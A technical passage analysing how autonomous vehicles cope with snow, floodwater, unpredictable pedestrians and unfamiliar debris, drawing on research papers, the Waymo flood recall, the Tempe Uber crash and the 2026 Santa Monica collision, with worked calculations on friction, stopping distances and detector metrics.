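AR-CADPG's error was 45% lower than DDPG's, and the adversary alone accounts for 8 cm of the 19 cm reduction. The rest is harder to attribute. The abstract credits a combination of memory, adversarial training and attention, but the winning algorithm, as the paper describes it, has no recurrent memory. The paper also doesn't explain how AR-CADPG gets its distance from the lane centre when snow hides the markings. If the simulator supplied the true value, the task was much easier than it would be on a real road.

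The friction values limit the result more. Aghdasian and colleagues describe a friction coefficient of 0.5 as typical of icy or compacted snow, but that value is closer to wet asphalt's, and packed snow is usually at 0.3 or below. A bend with a radius of 50 metres requires a coefficient of about 0.39 at 50 km/h, so a car on a surface with 0.5 can take it without sliding. At 0.2, the car would slide at any speed above 36 km/h. The paper does not give the speeds of its test drives, so it is unclear how often the simulated tyres came near their grip limit. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is also a mild test of changed dynamics, and training across many friction values would be a harder one.

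As well as running simulations, the researchers tested a small robot car on an indoor track. They laid out lanes on tatami mats, scattered artificial snow and used patches of oil to reduce grip. The car tracked its own motion with a camera and inertial sensors. After further training on a limited set of real drives, AR-CADPG reportedly followed the path more steadily than AR-RDPG and recovered better from disturbances. The paper gives no measurements from this trial, and a model car on oily mats cannot reproduce the weight or tyres of a road vehicle on ice.

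### Water of unknown depth

A flooded road poses a different problem from ice, because the car may detect the water but be unable to determine whether it can drive through. A camera records only the surface of muddy water, and a lidar pulse tends to reflect away or return from the surface, so water ten centimetres deep can produce almost the same sensor data as water a metre deep.

Deep water reduces a car's grip by lifting it. A floor 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide displaces about 800 kilograms of water for every 10 centimetres the water rises above it. Until water leaks in, a 2,000-kilogram car with water 20 centimetres above its floor therefore presses on the road with less than 400 kilograms. At μ = 0.5, its tyres can then resist a sideways force of about 1,900 newtons. A current of 2 metres per second pushes on the car's submerged side with about 1,800 newtons, so a slightly faster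 current would carry the car away.

A map that stores road heights could supply the missing depth, since the surface of still water is level. If the lowest point of an underpass lies 50 centimetres below the edge of the water, the water there is 50 centimetres deep. Other traffic also provides evidence, because a similar car that has just crossed with its wheels half covered shows that the crossing was possible a moment ago.

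### The Waymo flood recall

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio, Texas, according to San Antonio Express-News reporting summarised in WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). On 20 April, another empty Waymo robotaxi in the city drove into floodwater from Salado Creek, which swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later.

The severe weather on 20 April was public knowledge. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports two flash flood warnings in the area and 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain at the city's airport that day.

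By Waymo's account to the regulator, the error was in the vehicle's decision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit and "proceeded at reduced speed". The report defines the defect as the vehicle's behavior on higher-speed roads, where it "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Slowing down is a sensible response to an ordinary puddle, but the policy seems to have only adjusted the car's speed when it needed to decide whether to continue.

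The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo restricted operations on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on the recall on 24 April. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not correct the software's faulty decision. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required an amended report describing it.

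The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), videographer Rachael Knudsen described her ride, which took two and a half hours. The car got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and an agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and got out by itself. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane and got stuck again, while other cars moved more easily through shallower water in the left-hand lane.

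Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding began before authorities issued a flash flood advisory. That explains why a control based on alerts came too late, but not why the car entered water that its passenger could see. The church car park was not a higher-speed road, and the two other places may not have been either, so the recall may have defined the defect too narrowly. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main.

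The same software could also be too cautious. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo in Austin stopped for water on the road and blocked traffic, while witnesses said that drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. A lower threshold for stopping prevents misses like the one at Salado Creek but causes more false alarms like this one, though better information about water depth could reduce both.

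Waymo halted service in five cities after the Atlanta storm, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A few days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) listed six. Rides in San Antonio resumed in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists faster weather alerts, better floodwater detection and adjusted navigation among the changes. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

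By October Waymo said it had fixed the flooding issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the September software is the final remedy NHTSA asked for. Waymo has not published figures on how well its cars detect floodwater or judge depth.

### The San Francisco pauses

A storm on 18 November 2026 tested the updated fleet. Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and already reduced the number of cars on the road, but the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded robotaxis.

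At about 11 a.m., Waymo suspended its robotaxi service throughout the Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection on Oak Street and another sat disabled in floodwater on Bayshore Boulevard.

Unlike the San Antonio car, the Oak Street car stopped for the floodwater. It stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers, in one of the few lanes still passable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping protected the car and anyone in it but held up other traffic during an emergency. A minimal risk condition therefore depends on where the car stops. A vehicle that recognises a flood from further away has more chance of turning onto another street or parking out of the way.

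Another passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction on Fell Street. Infobae, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that company staff remotely moved it to the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. Remote help this slow is of little use if the water is rising.

Service resumed the next day, but Waymo paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the rain arrived. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official requests to avoid unnecessary travel. By Waymo's account, no forecast had given it such notice in Atlanta.

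The public evidence on the November cases comes from passengers, bystanders' videos, the mayor and Waymo. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, links no regulator or court document to the events of 18 November. It is therefore unknown whether the stranded cars misjudged the depth, detected the water too late or stopped as designed.

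### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo does not yet offer regular commercial service in snow and ice. The company launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles in snow and other winter conditions there two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Waymo reported in 2025 that it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. On closed courses, the company exposes the system to extreme situations such as losing traction on ice. It uses simulation to practise for rare events, such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025, and to keep practising after the snow has melted. Waymo says the car adapts to what it "sees (and feels)", which suggests that it combines a visual estimate of the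 surface with feedback from the tyres. The car also takes cues from other road users.

In March 2026 Waymo released footage from six locations. Hunt (2026) notes in PhillyVoice that the Philadelphia street shown had just been ploughed and had only a light dusting of snow, while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit faced harder conditions. Autonomous tests in Philadelphia still had a driver on board. Much of the work Waymo described to Hunt involved running the service rather than driving: charging batteries in the cold, learning how each city clears its streets, and finding places to drop off passengers among snowbanks.

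The mileage, the films and the descriptions of the tests all come from Waymo. Tens of thousands of miles are less than 0.1% of the 100 million autonomous miles that Waymo reported at the time, and too few to reveal much about rare crashes. If a car drove 50,000 miles on snow without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash in about 17,000 miles, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo has not said how many crashes or slides occurred in those miles, or how many of them were on ice.

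To check whether a car recognises a slippery surface before it needs the grip, outside testers would need the measured friction along a test route, the software's friction estimate at each point and the distance at which the car began to slow down. Film of a car driving smoothly through snow cannot show this.

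## Pedestrians who behave unexpectedly

Pedestrians, like tyres, are part of the dynamics T. A car can measure a pedestrian's position to within a few centimetres and still be wrong about where she will be in two seconds. "Erratic" here means behaviour to which the prediction model assigned a low probability, whatever the person's reasons. A woman who crosses a main road in a straight line at a steady pace is therefore erratic if the software never predicts crossings at that spot, while a man juggling on the pavement is not if the model correctly predicts that he will stay there.

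Forecasts of pedestrian movement fail in three main ways. A pedestrian in plain view may change course, so the software has to revise its forecast quickly. The software may misclassify a person and forecast her movement as if she were a car or a post. Or a person may come out from behind a parked van, where the car had no forecast for her, and avoiding her then depends mostly on how slowly the car was already going.

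Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as -log₂ p, in bits. If a model gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 90% chance of waiting and she waits, the surprise is 0.15 bits. An event with a probability of 0.1% carries about 10 bits. Some people are hard to predict, so high surprise doesn't always mean the model is bad. A child chasing a ball might have eight equally likely next moves, and a good model would assign each a probability of 1/8 and so predict an average surprise of 3 bits. Surprise that stays well above the average the model predicted is a warning sign that the model is bad.

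### Several futures with weights

A learned trajectory predictor uses the recent positions of each road user, usually with a map, to predict several possible paths and the probability of each. It predicts several because a single path would often be useless. If a pedestrian is equally likely to stay at the kerb or to be 3 metres into the road, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average position, 1.5 metres into the road, where she will almost certainly not be.

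In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) contrast these networks with older rule-based methods. The best known, the Social Force Model, treats each person as a particle attracted to a destination and repelled by obstacles and other people. It is fast, but people don't always follow its rules. Networks learn from recorded movements instead, but they require heavy computation and their forecasts are hard to explain. Lu and colleagues add that most of the earlier work they review does not account for uncertainty in its predictions.

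Predictors are usually scored by average displacement error, the mean distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. This average can hide large errors in the rare cases that matter most. Suppose 990 of 1,000 pedestrians behave normally and 10 run into the road. One predictor is off by 0.30 metres for the normal pedestrians and by 4 metres, about the width of a lane, for the runners, which averages 0.337 metres. A second is off by 0.34 metres for the normal pedestrians but by only 1 metre for the runners, which averages 0.347 metres. The first predictor scores better, although its error for the runners is four times as large.

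Another gap arises when a predictor outputs several possible paths, because researchers commonly score only the path closest to what happened and ignore its weight. A predictor that gave the run into the road a weight of 0.1% then scores as well as one that gave it 20%, although a planner that disregards risks below 1% would brake only for the latter. Scoring by surprise penalises the low weight, giving 10 bits for 0.1% and 2.3 bits for 20%, but the penalty shrinks to less than 0.1 bits when averaged over all 1,000 pedestrians. A useful test therefore separates the errors for people who enter the car's path from the errors for everyone else.

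### The noisily rational model

Another kind of predictor starts from what a person is trying to do. It assumes that she has a goal and usually, but not always, takes the step that serves it best. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write the probability of a step u from position x as

P(u | x; β) = exp(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ_u' exp(β·Q(x, u'))

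Q is the value of the step, and the sum runs over all the steps she could take. In their example, Q is −1 times the sum of the step's length and the distance that would then remain to the goal. The coefficient β sets how strongly value determines behaviour. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and as β grows the best step becomes almost certain.

Suppose a woman is walking to a bus stop 10 metres away and takes steps of 1 metre. A step forward has a value of -10, a step to either side about -11.05, and a step back -12. The probabilities are then:

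| β | Forward | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.003% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 | 54% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

Economists and cognitive scientists traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues prefer to call it model confidence, because a low β can reflect a gap in the robot's model rather than irrational behavior. For example, if a woman walks around spilt coffee that the robot's model doesn't include, her sensible detour leads to a low β.

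### Updating β from observed steps

The robot doesn't know β, so it keeps a probability for each possible value and revises it after every step, using Bayes' rule:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x; β) × old b(β)

Suppose the software considers only two hypotheses, that the woman is predictable and that she is unpredictable, and starts with a 10% probability that she is unpredictable. She then takes two odd steps, each ten times more likely if she is unpredictable. The odds that she is unpredictable rise from 1 to 9 at the start to 10 to 9 after the first step, a probability of about 53%, and to 100 to 9 after the second, or about 92%. The software can calculate this without knowing why she moved that way.

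The estimated probability that a pedestrian is unpredictable falls more slowly than it rises. If an ordinary step is four times more likely from a predictable person than from an unpredictable one, it takes four ordinary steps to bring the probability from 92% to below 10%. Fisac and colleagues also shift the probabilities back towards an even spread between measurements, which gives old observations less weight. They found that about ten values of β were enough for a clear improvement over a fixed value.

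A car would probably need longer to notice a change in a pedestrian's movement than the robot in the experiment, where an indoor motion capture system measured people's positions about 235 times a second. If a car measures a pedestrian's position every tenth of a second with an error of 5 centimetres, the error in the calculated speed is about 0.7 metres per second, half of walking pace. Measuring over half a second cuts the error to 0.14 metres per second, but two time steps then take a full second, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres. Treating every reading as independent evidence would be faster but wrong, because ten readings can all come from the same sidestep.

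### Wider margins, and a car that stops for everyone

Lu and colleagues turn the belief into a forecast by simulating many copies of the person. Each copy gets a goal and a value of β drawn at random from the current belief, then moves step by step according to the formula. The share of copies in each part of the map at each future moment is the probability that the person will be there. Running the copies in parallel on a graphics processor lets the robot refresh its forecast 125 times a second. One example they give of a sudden change is a person stopping to check their phone.

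The planner then looks for the best path whose chance of collision stays below a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%. Lu and colleagues instead heavily penalized any position with a collision probability of 10% or more. When β falls, the copies spread out, more paths exceed the limit, and the vehicle has to slow down or pass further from the pedestrian.

Fisac and colleagues estimate a path's risk by its highest value at any one moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic. A path with a 0.8% risk at each of five separate moments could have a total risk of almost 4% and still pass the 1% test. They argue that the robot keeps replanning, so it never has to finish a plan that has become dangerous. This argument is more convincing for their robot, a small quadcopter planning at no more than 0.25 metres per second, than for a car that needs 12 metres of dry road to stop from 50 km/h.

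The test used 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated quadcopter flying through the same space. One version of the method updated β, and the other two fixed it at 10 (always confident) or 0.05 (never confident). When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot had no information about, the updating version kept a greater distance and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the list, the distances were similar, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

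Surprisingly, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people in the coffee test than the one that updated its confidence. This may be because a low β describes aimless wandering, which doesn't cover much ground. Four random steps of 0.7 metres typically take a person about 1.4 metres from where she started, while four steps in one direction take her 2.8 metres. A very uncertain forecast can therefore still underestimate how far someone will go when she walks purposefully towards a goal that is not on the list. Lu and colleagues estimate β and the goal together, which helps only if the list includes the right goal.

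In *Robust Policy Search for an Agile Ground Vehicle Under Perception Uncertainty*, Sefati, Mishra and colleagues compare two driving policies for a one-fifth-scale vehicle. One always swerves around a pedestrian by the same amount. The other multiplies the swerve by the uncertainty in the pedestrian's position and takes her likely destination into account. Across 100 simulated runs, the adaptive policy kept the vehicle an average of 2.01 metres from the edge of the area where the pedestrian might be, compared with 0.71 metres for the fixed policy. The vehicle never entered that area under the adaptive policy, but did so in 5 runs under the fixed one.

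In the simulation, the vehicle strayed less from its track under the adaptive policy than under the fixed one when detection was perfect (1.21 metres against 1.61), but further when detection was uncertain (up to 3.71 metres against 2.62). A deviation of 3.71 metres is wider than a typical traffic lane, so a car on a city street would usually have to slow down instead. On the real vehicle, both policies completed all ten runs, so only the simulation showed a difference between them.

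A car that slows from 40 to 20 km/h for 20 metres each time it passes someone near the kerb loses 1.8 seconds per person, or three minutes per hundred people. If it treats each of them as likely to run into the road, it will not get down a shopping street at all. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Fisac and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the ability to get anything done.

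Part of the problem is that their model assumes people do not react to the robot. Most people at a kerb wait because a car is coming, and a forecast that ignores this overstates how many will cross in front of it. But a forecast that relies on people waiting will fail with a child, or with someone looking at a phone. Evidence that a person has seen the car, such as a turn of the head, is therefore more useful for planning than another general estimate of how predictable that person is.

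### Misidentified: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, lit road, with one operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded and found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away.

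| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
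| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label mattered because the software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. Extending a line through two of her past positions would probably have shown that she was crossing, even without a label.

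The NTSB also found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, although it could still predict that they would cross if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians and measured their speed. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the changing labels and the lost history did at least as much harm as the missing rule about jaywalking.

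A one-day count that the NTSB requested after the crash found 66 pedestrians near the crash site, on a stretch of about 150 metres with no pavement, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. More driving alone would not have corrected the forecast, because the program's structure made a correct one almost impossible.

The delay used up the distance the car needed to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. With these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 71 km/h. It was still about 48 metres from Herzberg 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software labelled her a bicycle travelling along the next lane. If the software had correctly forecast her path at that moment, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

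The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop the car within its braking limits. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

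Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking. But the design relied entirely on the operator, who, according to NTSB, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

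Volvo's emergency braking system was switched off while Uber's system drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other 3. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes and to brake fully even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

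### People hidden behind vehicles

Better predictions of how visible pedestrians will move don't help when a child is hidden behind an SUV. The planner can only estimate how likely it is that someone is there and whether the car could stop if they came out. The car's speed and its sideways distance from the SUV therefore matter far more than how well it predicts pedestrians' movements.

Suppose a child runs out at 3 metres per second from behind a vehicle that a car is about to pass, with a gap of 1 metre between the two. The child enters the car's path a third of a second after coming into view. At 40 km/h, the car covers 3.7 metres in that time, but it needs 10.1 metres to stop on a dry road if it starts to brake after 0.2 seconds. If the car is between 3.7 and 10.1 metres away when the child appears, it cannot stop in time. This danger zone is 6.4 metres long at 40 km/h, about 2.1 metres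 at 25 km/h and about 0.6 metres at 15 km/h.

An extra metre of space doubles the distance the child must run to reach the car's path. At 25 km/h that removes the danger zone, although a narrow street with oncoming traffic may not have room for the extra metre. A planner that allowed for a hidden child at every gap would drive very slowly past every row of parked cars, so it needs information about where children are likely to be. A map with school locations and opening times provides some of that information before any sensor detects a child.

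### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge. It braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact. The child stood up at once and walked to the pavement, and the company called the emergency services. Using its "peer-reviewed model", Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

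NHTSA opened a defect investigation five days after the collision to examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica police said that the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported.

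The most detailed version comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the car. The 9-year-old got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, which NHTSA had described as double-parked. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph (40 km/h) zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone. It hit the child near its front right headlight, and the child reported minor injuries.

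The NTSB confirms Waymo's figure for the approach speed but gives no impact speed, and it has not yet determined the cause. The location of the damage shows that the child, who came from the car's left, had crossed most of its width before contact. If the car had slowed slightly earlier, the child might have got clear.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how slowly the car would have had to travel to avoid hitting the child. At a constant rate of braking, the distance that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph will stop a car travelling at √(17² - 6²), or 15.9 mph. A car travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone just behind it, would therefore have stopped before reaching the child, provided that the child appeared at the same distance. The company's speeds are rounded, so the margin is uncertain. But the reduction needed still appears small enough that NHTSA's question about caution near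 the school matters at least as much as how quickly the car braked.

NTSB also reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school before turning into the street where the collision happened, which was a strong clue that a school was nearby. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software used that information to choose a lower speed.

### Comparison with a human driver

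Waymo's figure of 14 mph comes from a model, so it depends on how quickly the modeled driver reacts. If both the car and the driver brake at 0.8 g, the figures imply that the driver starts braking only about 0.27 seconds after the car. Reacting a tenth of a second sooner or later would change the driver's impact speed to about 12 or 16 mph. Waymo did not name the model or give its reaction time in its January account.

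Waymo has used a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). In Waymo slides, Victor connects it to work by Engström and colleagues that explains response times through surprise. On this view, drivers react once the scene differs enough from what they expected, rather than to a fixed signal such as brake lights. They would therefore react faster to a child who bursts out of a gap than to one who drifts towards the road.

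In June, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people constantly try to minimise surprise (Engadget, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). The simulated driver updates its beliefs about what other road users intend and chooses its manoeuvres accordingly. The underlying paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), reports that the model closely reproduces drivers' response times and choice of manoeuvre in two recent driving simulator studies.

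These results support the model as a description of how people react, but they don't show whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph past a queue of parents outside a school. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which uses NIEON to assess Waymo's cars in reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has begun, and measures only the response. Waymo's claim about Santa Monica appears to have the same limit, since it concerns a human driver "in this same situation". An attentive driver who had seen the children and the crossing guard might have approached more slowly, and by Waymo's figures, driving 2 mph slower could have been enough.

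## Wind-blown debris and other unfamiliar objects

Sensors usually measure a loose tarpaulin or a tumbleweed correctly, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data. The hard part is inferring from those measurements whether the object could damage the car or hurt someone.

### Why a plastic bag is hard to interpret

A cardboard box in the lane may be empty or hold 15 kilograms of tools. Cameras and lidar measure only its surface, so they produce the same data either way. Software normally infers such missing information from an object's class label. Once it labels an object "car", it can assume that the object weighs over a tonne and will move along the lane. It has no such default for a bag, whose path depends on gusts and the wake of passing vehicles.

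Tracking software miscalculates the speed of objects that change shape, because it estimates speed from the movement of the box it draws around each object. If a sheet unfolds from 1 metre wide to 3 metres in half a second while one edge stays in place, the centre of its box moves 1 metre, and the tracker calculates a false speed of 2 metres per second.

Lidar measures the distance to a surface, whether the surface is polythene or steel. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, they are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres. At that distance, about four beams hit a puffed-up bag 40 centimetres across, enough for it to register as a small solid obstacle. A row of beams has only about an even chance of hitting a steel plate 10 centimetres high. If the plate is dark, it absorbs most of the light, and if it is smooth, it can reflect the pulse away from the car.

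Radar can help, because radio waves pass through thin, dry plastic but reflect strongly from metal. A lidar return without a radar return therefore suggests something light. This is only a hint, since dry wood also reflects radio waves weakly and a flat steel plate can deflect them away from the car. A bag that sticks to a sensor's window corrupts its measurements, as mud does.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

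A *closed-set* model assumes that everything it meets belongs to one of the classes in its training data. *SAFe* (2026), like much research in this field, uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a data set of labelled street images. The network computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the model's classes, leaving none for "something else". A model with three classes (pedestrian, car and road) might give scores of 12, 10 and 10 to a person half hidden behind a car, and 2, 0 and 0 to a tarpaulin. Both get a 79% probability of "pedestrian", because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The tarpaulin's low scores were a sign that it resembled none of the classes, but softmax removes that information.

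An *open-set* model can also label an object as unknown. An *open-world* model also sorts unknown objects into new groups, so it could recognise a second tarpaulin as similar to the first. Neither output indicates whether the car should brake, but an open-set model at least avoids forecasting a tarpaulin's path as if it were a pedestrian's.

### Anomaly scores for image regions

An anomaly detector gives each pixel a score that rises as the pixel looks less like the training data. The simplest score, 1 minus the highest class probability, is 0.21 for both the person and the tarpaulin above, so it can't separate them. The highest raw score can, because it is 12 for the person and 2 for the tarpaulin.

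Other methods measure how far a pixel's features lie from those of every known class, or train the network on street scenes with random objects pasted in. Newer detectors often divide the image into regions first and look for regions that fit no known class. In every case, the software then uses a threshold to mark pixels and joins neighbouring marked pixels into objects.

A score for how unfamiliar something looks does not measure how dangerous it is, so a mural or a strange reflection in a puddle can get a high score and a strip of black tyre on dark asphalt a low one.

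### Benchmarks and recent results

*SegmentMeIfYouCan*, one of the main benchmarks, separates anomaly segmentation, which marks objects of any category absent from training, from road-obstacle segmentation, which marks any object on the road, familiar or not. For example, a camel beside the road counts only as an anomaly, while a bicycle lying in the lane, if bicycles were a training category, counts only as an obstacle.

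Fishyscapes includes Static, a set of images with artificially added objects, and Lost & Found, a set with real small items on the road. OoDIS adds labels for individual objects to images from both benchmarks. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such data sets, also lists Spotting the Unexpected, which tests anomaly segmentation in three dimensions.

Detectors are usually scored pixel by pixel. Average precision is the share of marked pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all detection rates, on a scale from 0 to 100. The false positive rate at 95% (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly marks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

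Even a low FPR95 can mean many false positives. A 2048 by 1024 image has about 2.1 million pixels. If an obstacle covers 2,000 of them, a detector with an FPR95 of 1% correctly marks 1,900 obstacle pixels but wrongly marks about 21,000 others. At 0.06%, the rate that *OoDDINO* (2025) reports on Lost & Found, it would wrongly mark about 1,300.

The Fishyscapes scores in the table are average precision values reported in *OoDDINO*. The OoDIS score is older and comes from the object-detection leaderboard on CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024).

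| Benchmark | What it tests | High score | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Artificially added objects | 95.26 | *OoDDINO* |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Real small objects on the road | 93.12 | *OoDDINO* |
| OoDIS, object detection | Finding each object separately | 36.22 in December 2024 | CodaLab |

These scores have risen substantially. *OoDDINO* reports an average precision of 93.12 on Lost & Found for its new method, compared with 40.34 for a softmax method from 2017. But gains on one set of images often do not carry over to another. A 2021 method based on raw scores raised the result on Static from 26.77 to 66.72 but scored only 22.74 on Lost & Found, worse than the 2017 method.

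A detector's score also depends on which pixels the evaluation counts. A small obstacle covers few pixels, and the detector can wrongly flag many more in the rest of a street scene, so it may score much better if only pixels on the road count. Ignoring everything off the road is reasonable for a box or a tyre. But on a level street, anything higher than the camera appears above the horizon, against buildings or sky, so software that examines only the road surface would miss an airborne tarpaulin until it came down.

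Pixel scores also give large objects more weight. If an image contains one object of 50,000 pixels and two of 500, a detector that finds only the large one has marked 98% of the anomalous pixels but only a third of the objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore adds measures that weight every object equally. On one of these, an F1 score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, the method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) scores 48.7 out of 100 on the anomaly images and 70.1 on the obstacle images. These results are less encouraging than the pixel scores in the table, although they come from a different method.

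None of these measures distinguishes harmless objects from dangerous ones, so a detector gets the same score for marking an empty bag as for marking a concrete block of the same size.

### Detecting anything that occupies space

The software can also do without categories and estimate only whether something solid is there. It divides the space around the car into small cells and keeps a probability for each that the cell is occupied. Every reading changes the odds:

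new odds = old odds × P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | empty)

Suppose a cell has a 1% chance of being occupied, and a laser return is 20 times more likely from an occupied cell than from an empty one. One return raises the chance that the cell is occupied to about 17%. A second return, if its error is independent of the first's, raises it to about 80%. Neural networks called occupancy networks can estimate similar probabilities from camera images.

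An occupancy grid marks the space an object fills without having to classify the object, so it can register both a tarpaulin and a sheet of plywood. But it also makes a bag look as solid as a concrete block. The method misses fewer objects but raises more false alarms, unless other evidence shows that the object is light.

Occupancy grids have trouble with small, fast objects. A 40-centimetre bag blowing along at 5 metres per second occupies part of a 20-centimetre cell for only 0.12 seconds, about one sweep of a lidar that scans ten times a second. Software that waits for a second return from the same cell will discard the bag, but also a flying piece of timber.

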